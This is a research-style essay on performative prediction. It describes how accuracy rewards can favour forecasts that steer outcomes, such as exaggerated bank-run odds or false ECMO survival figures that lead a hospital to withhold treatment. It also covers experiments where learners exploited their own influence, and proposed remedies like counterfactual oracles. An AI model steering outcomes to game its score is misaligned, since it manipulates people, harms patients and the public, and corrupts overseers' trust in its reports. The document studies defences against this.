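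Ordinary retraining would not favour the 100% forecast. If the newspaper retrained its system on the outcomes that followed each forecast, forecasts that started below 60% would settle at 10%, and those that started above 60% would settle at 90%. The system could still end up at 90% and do great harm, but only because it started above 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor a dishonest forecast, even when there is only one honest forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. A small exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it can improve the score overall by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose 70% is the honest forecast and each extra point announced raises the real chance by 0.2 points. Announcing 71% makes the forecast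 wrong by 0.8 points, which adds 0.00006 to the expected squared error, while the more predictable outcome reduces it by 0.0008. The lowest expected error comes from announcing about 77%, when the real chance is 71%.

With squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the real chance by at most half the strength of the influence, or 10 points in this example. Simulations of simple invented situations often produced errors of more than 5 to 10%.

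### Two outcomes, and more than two

For a yes-or-no question, a better reward can solve much of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if designers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the outcome, they can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like.

Such a rule penalises some errors far more heavily than others. Suppose changing the announced forecast by one percentage point can move the real chance by up to half a point, and the designers want the forecast to be within 1 point of the truth. The paper's rule penalises a small error near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A system trained this way might forecast badly near 50%, where the penalty for errors is very small. The researchers prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially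 as the permitted error shrinks. If several forecasts would be honest, as in the bank example, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

No proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is accurate when the forecast can influence which of three or more outcomes occurs, such as recovery, survival with a disability or death. In some situations, the best-scoring forecast will be wrong by an amount that depends on how strongly it influences the outcome. When that influence is weak, halving it roughly halves the unavoidable error.

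Designers can also score forecasts using more information than the forecast and the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits for yes-or-no predictions and describes a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### The argument about oracle AI

Some researchers have proposed *oracle AI*, a system that only answers questions, as a safer alternative to one that pursues goals in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) object in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" raises a similar worry.

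Rewarding a system for accuracy can also reward it for steering outcomes. If its forecasts affect outcomes, and some outcomes are easier to predict than others, the forecasts that bring about the predictable outcomes score highest, whether or not those outcomes are good for people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an extreme version of this worry, that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

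This reasoning identifies the best-scoring forecast, but training may never produce a system that gives it. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if nobody trains for it directly. A system might compare possible forecasts by estimating how each would score once people react to it. Developers or markets might keep the systems that score best in use, as in the example of the 20 hospitals. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect events. Developers might also build powerful systems by methods other than the usual small corrections to a model's settings.

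For most current risk scores, selection by developers is the most realistic of these. A simple formula for readmission risk does not account for how nurses will react to it, but a hospital can easily replace it with one that looks more accurate. People can also steer outcomes deliberately. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with influential predictions can use them to move people towards more profitable outcomes.

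### Experiments on simple learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning programs exploit their own influence. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the program's score, and *revealed* if the program would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. For a model trained on fixed records, a strong incentive to steer outcomes may be present, but the training never reveals it.

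In the first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Without steering, the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the second every round cuts the average total squared error per round from 2 to about 1.25.

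Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model's settings step by step to reduce its current error, passed the test by predicting close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, in which several programs learn side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make their own later predictions easier. The measure of error had not changed, but programs that had already done this were more likely to be copied.

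The second test was a game in which cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point and added a full point to the next round's reward. The researchers set the programs to maximise only the immediate reward, so the programs should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced failures, but so did Q-learning, a common method, even with no copying between programs. In three of five runs, the Q-learning program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating again when the reward for the previous cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current move.

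The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step so that any steering benefited another program. In most cases this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, but in one setting programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing a reader an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the articles they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and made the readership converge on a single type of reader faster.

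These experiments are good evidence that a change in training method can reveal an incentive to steer, even when the stated goal stays the same. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the influence into small artificial environments. They are also weak evidence about language models, which can reason about how people will react to an answer.

Training a forecaster can change what it forecasts, as a newer experiment with language models shows. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in when a user disagreed. The predictions were poor, with a correlation of only 0.04 between stated and actual behaviour. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour. The change could be a side effect of the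 training, and the experiment does not show that a model changed its behaviour to make its predictions come true.

### Rewarding only hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which receives a reward only when nobody sees its answer. In a small random share of cases, a machine hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. In all other cases people read the answer and the system gets no reward. If E stands for hiding the answer, the reward is

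R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity the system has to forecast, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the average value of F when nobody sees the forecast. This uses a hidden-score group for training as well as for measurement, and what it rewards is foresight.

The researchers tested the idea on the profits of 26 invented companies. When the system published a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the system learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, which would match the profit after publication, would have been 10.5. The system's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published.

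*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that a counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for steering outcomes, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer. But its answers can still affect outcomes. It might correctly report that 20% of a group of transplant patients would survive if no one saw its predictions, and a hospital might then refuse ECMO to all of them.

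A forecast of what would happen if nobody acted on it may be the right kind for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acts on them. An investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast is published needs a figure that accounts for the forecast's own effects.

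Collecting the training data is also slow. If a system hides 1% of its answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 usable outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer the first has hidden, since the second answer would bring back the influence. Hiding one risk score might therefore not be enough in a hospital that uses several. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world. This avoids withholding real answers, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

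Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This might prevent elaborate manipulation, but it would not help much with risk scores, because even a choice between "high" and "low" can determine whether a patient gets treatment.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Forecasting the outcome of each possible action can be accurate even when no single forecast can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so no single figure can be right. A forecaster who says "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is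 right whatever the officials do.

This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the officials' decision and nothing else influences both the decision and infections. If people stay at home because they read the forecast, infections could be low even without distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that researchers who know only which things affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists if and only if these conditions hold.

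Even when a correct forecast exists, a reward for accuracy can favour a false one. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would survive with ECMO and 5% without it, and a hospital chooses whichever option has the higher forecast. If the system reports these rates correctly, the hospital uses ECMO and the system's average squared error is 0.21. If it instead reports 4% with ECMO and 5% without it, the hospital withholds ECMO and the error falls to 0.0475. The false 4% forecast doesn't add to the error because no patient gets ECMO, so it is never tested.

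Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this problem in general. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster for good results, such as survivors, and add a small bonus for accuracy. If the best action is always at least 10 percentage points better than the next, the bonus should be worth less than 10 points, so that the forecaster never gains by recommending the worse action. The hospital would have to put a number on everything it cares about, including side effects and cost.

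Their other solution removes the advantage of easy cases. For each group of n people who received the same action, the forecaster's penalty is

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(n − 1).

The second part subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. A correct forecast then has an average penalty of zero whether survival is 30% or 5%, so the system gains nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option. But the rule still doesn't score forecasts for actions nobody takes. The system could forecast 4% for ECMO without penalty, although it would no longer gain anything by doing so.

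Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete, rewarding each for its own accuracy minus its rival's. Suppose the first announces 4% survival with ECMO and the second, which is honest, announces 30%. The hospital believes the more hopeful forecast and uses ECMO. The second forecaster wins because its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.278 for the first. Steering the hospital towards a case that is easier to predict would improve both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither would earn a higher reward.

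Hudson proves that this competition leads to the best action if every forecaster knows the true chances. In a toy environment, it also removed manipulation that systems had already learned. In a real hospital, though, both systems might have learned from the same records, in which no such patient ever received ECMO. If both predicted 4%, neither would lose, and the hospital would never discover the mistake.

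### A predictor trained without regard to consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the consequences of forecasts out of training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not use the results of its deployed forecasts to adjust it or choose between versions of it. Developers can add later outcomes to a new system's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

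The system may still predict its own influence. For the bank, it would estimate the risk of a run after each possible announcement. Separate software, with written rules that people can inspect, would then choose what to announce. If several forecasts would prove accurate once announced, the software could pick the 10% forecast because it would do the least harm. If none would, it could pick the one closest to the risk it would produce. It could also withhold any forecast that would be too dangerous to release.

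This division of labour is sensible because the rules for choosing an announcement are open to inspection. But the rules still depend on knowing how people would react to announcements that nobody has made before.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They put the probability at no more than C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 10, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training does not reward. These arguments are based on a design rather than on measurements of a working system.

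By design, the argument excludes mistakes caused by too little data, which is a large omission for risk scores. The hospital model that gives a transplant patient a 9% chance of survival may have learned from fixed records with no reward for steering, and the patient may still die because of its forecast. If developers add that death to the next system's training data, they also need to record that doctors withheld ECMO because of a forecast.

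The ban on using deployed results would also conflict with ordinary quality control, in which a hospital replaces a model whose accuracy has fallen. If the hospital chose the replacement by accuracy in use, it would reintroduce the selection that Bengio and colleagues want to exclude. Choosing by accuracy in a hidden-score group would be much safer, because steering cannot improve accuracy there while the scores stay hidden.

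### Forecasting contests and forecasts in use

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, concludes that AI systems now probably forecast world events about as well as people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. ForecastBench is the institute's own test of forecasting ability.

Forecasting tests and contests come close to a silent run. One question in a contest this year, for example, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A bot's entry is very unlikely to change how many people buy a car, so the bot's accuracy on such a question comes almost entirely from foresight.

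However, some of the bot's foresight may come from market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench questions that come with a market price, which reflects what traders expect. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters had done worse than the price they received, and none had clearly beaten it. If traders treat a forecast that mostly repeats the price as independent confirmation, the forecast could help keep a mistaken price in place.

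Predictions can influence some outcomes more easily than others. The online post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a suspicious 2017 poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of sitting US senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock later said he would take a hard look at running. The post also describes a 2014 forecast of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases if nobody intervened, which proved far too high but was later credited with helping to trigger the international response.

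AI forecasts are beginning to reach the public in a similar way. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from three AI forecasters beside those of experts and an online forecasting community. The more people act on such figures, the less a contest result indicates how accurate they are in use, though publication alone does not prove that they influence anyone.

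Suppose that during a contest almost nobody acts on the forecasts, so each percentage point in an announced forecast moves the real chance of the event by only 0.01 points. With squared error, the best-scoring forecast is then at most half a point from the truth. If banks, newspapers and voters later rely on the same system, and each announced point moves the real chance by 0.5 points, the gap could reach 25 points. A system that won the contest with honest forecasts would not start exaggerating just because more people used it, unless it had learned to take its influence into account. But if its developer kept updating it to improve its score on public forecasts, the updates could favour exaggeration.

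The influence would also become harder to measure. A hospital can hide some patients' scores and show the rest, but there is only one national election, and nobody can hide the forecast from half the voters.
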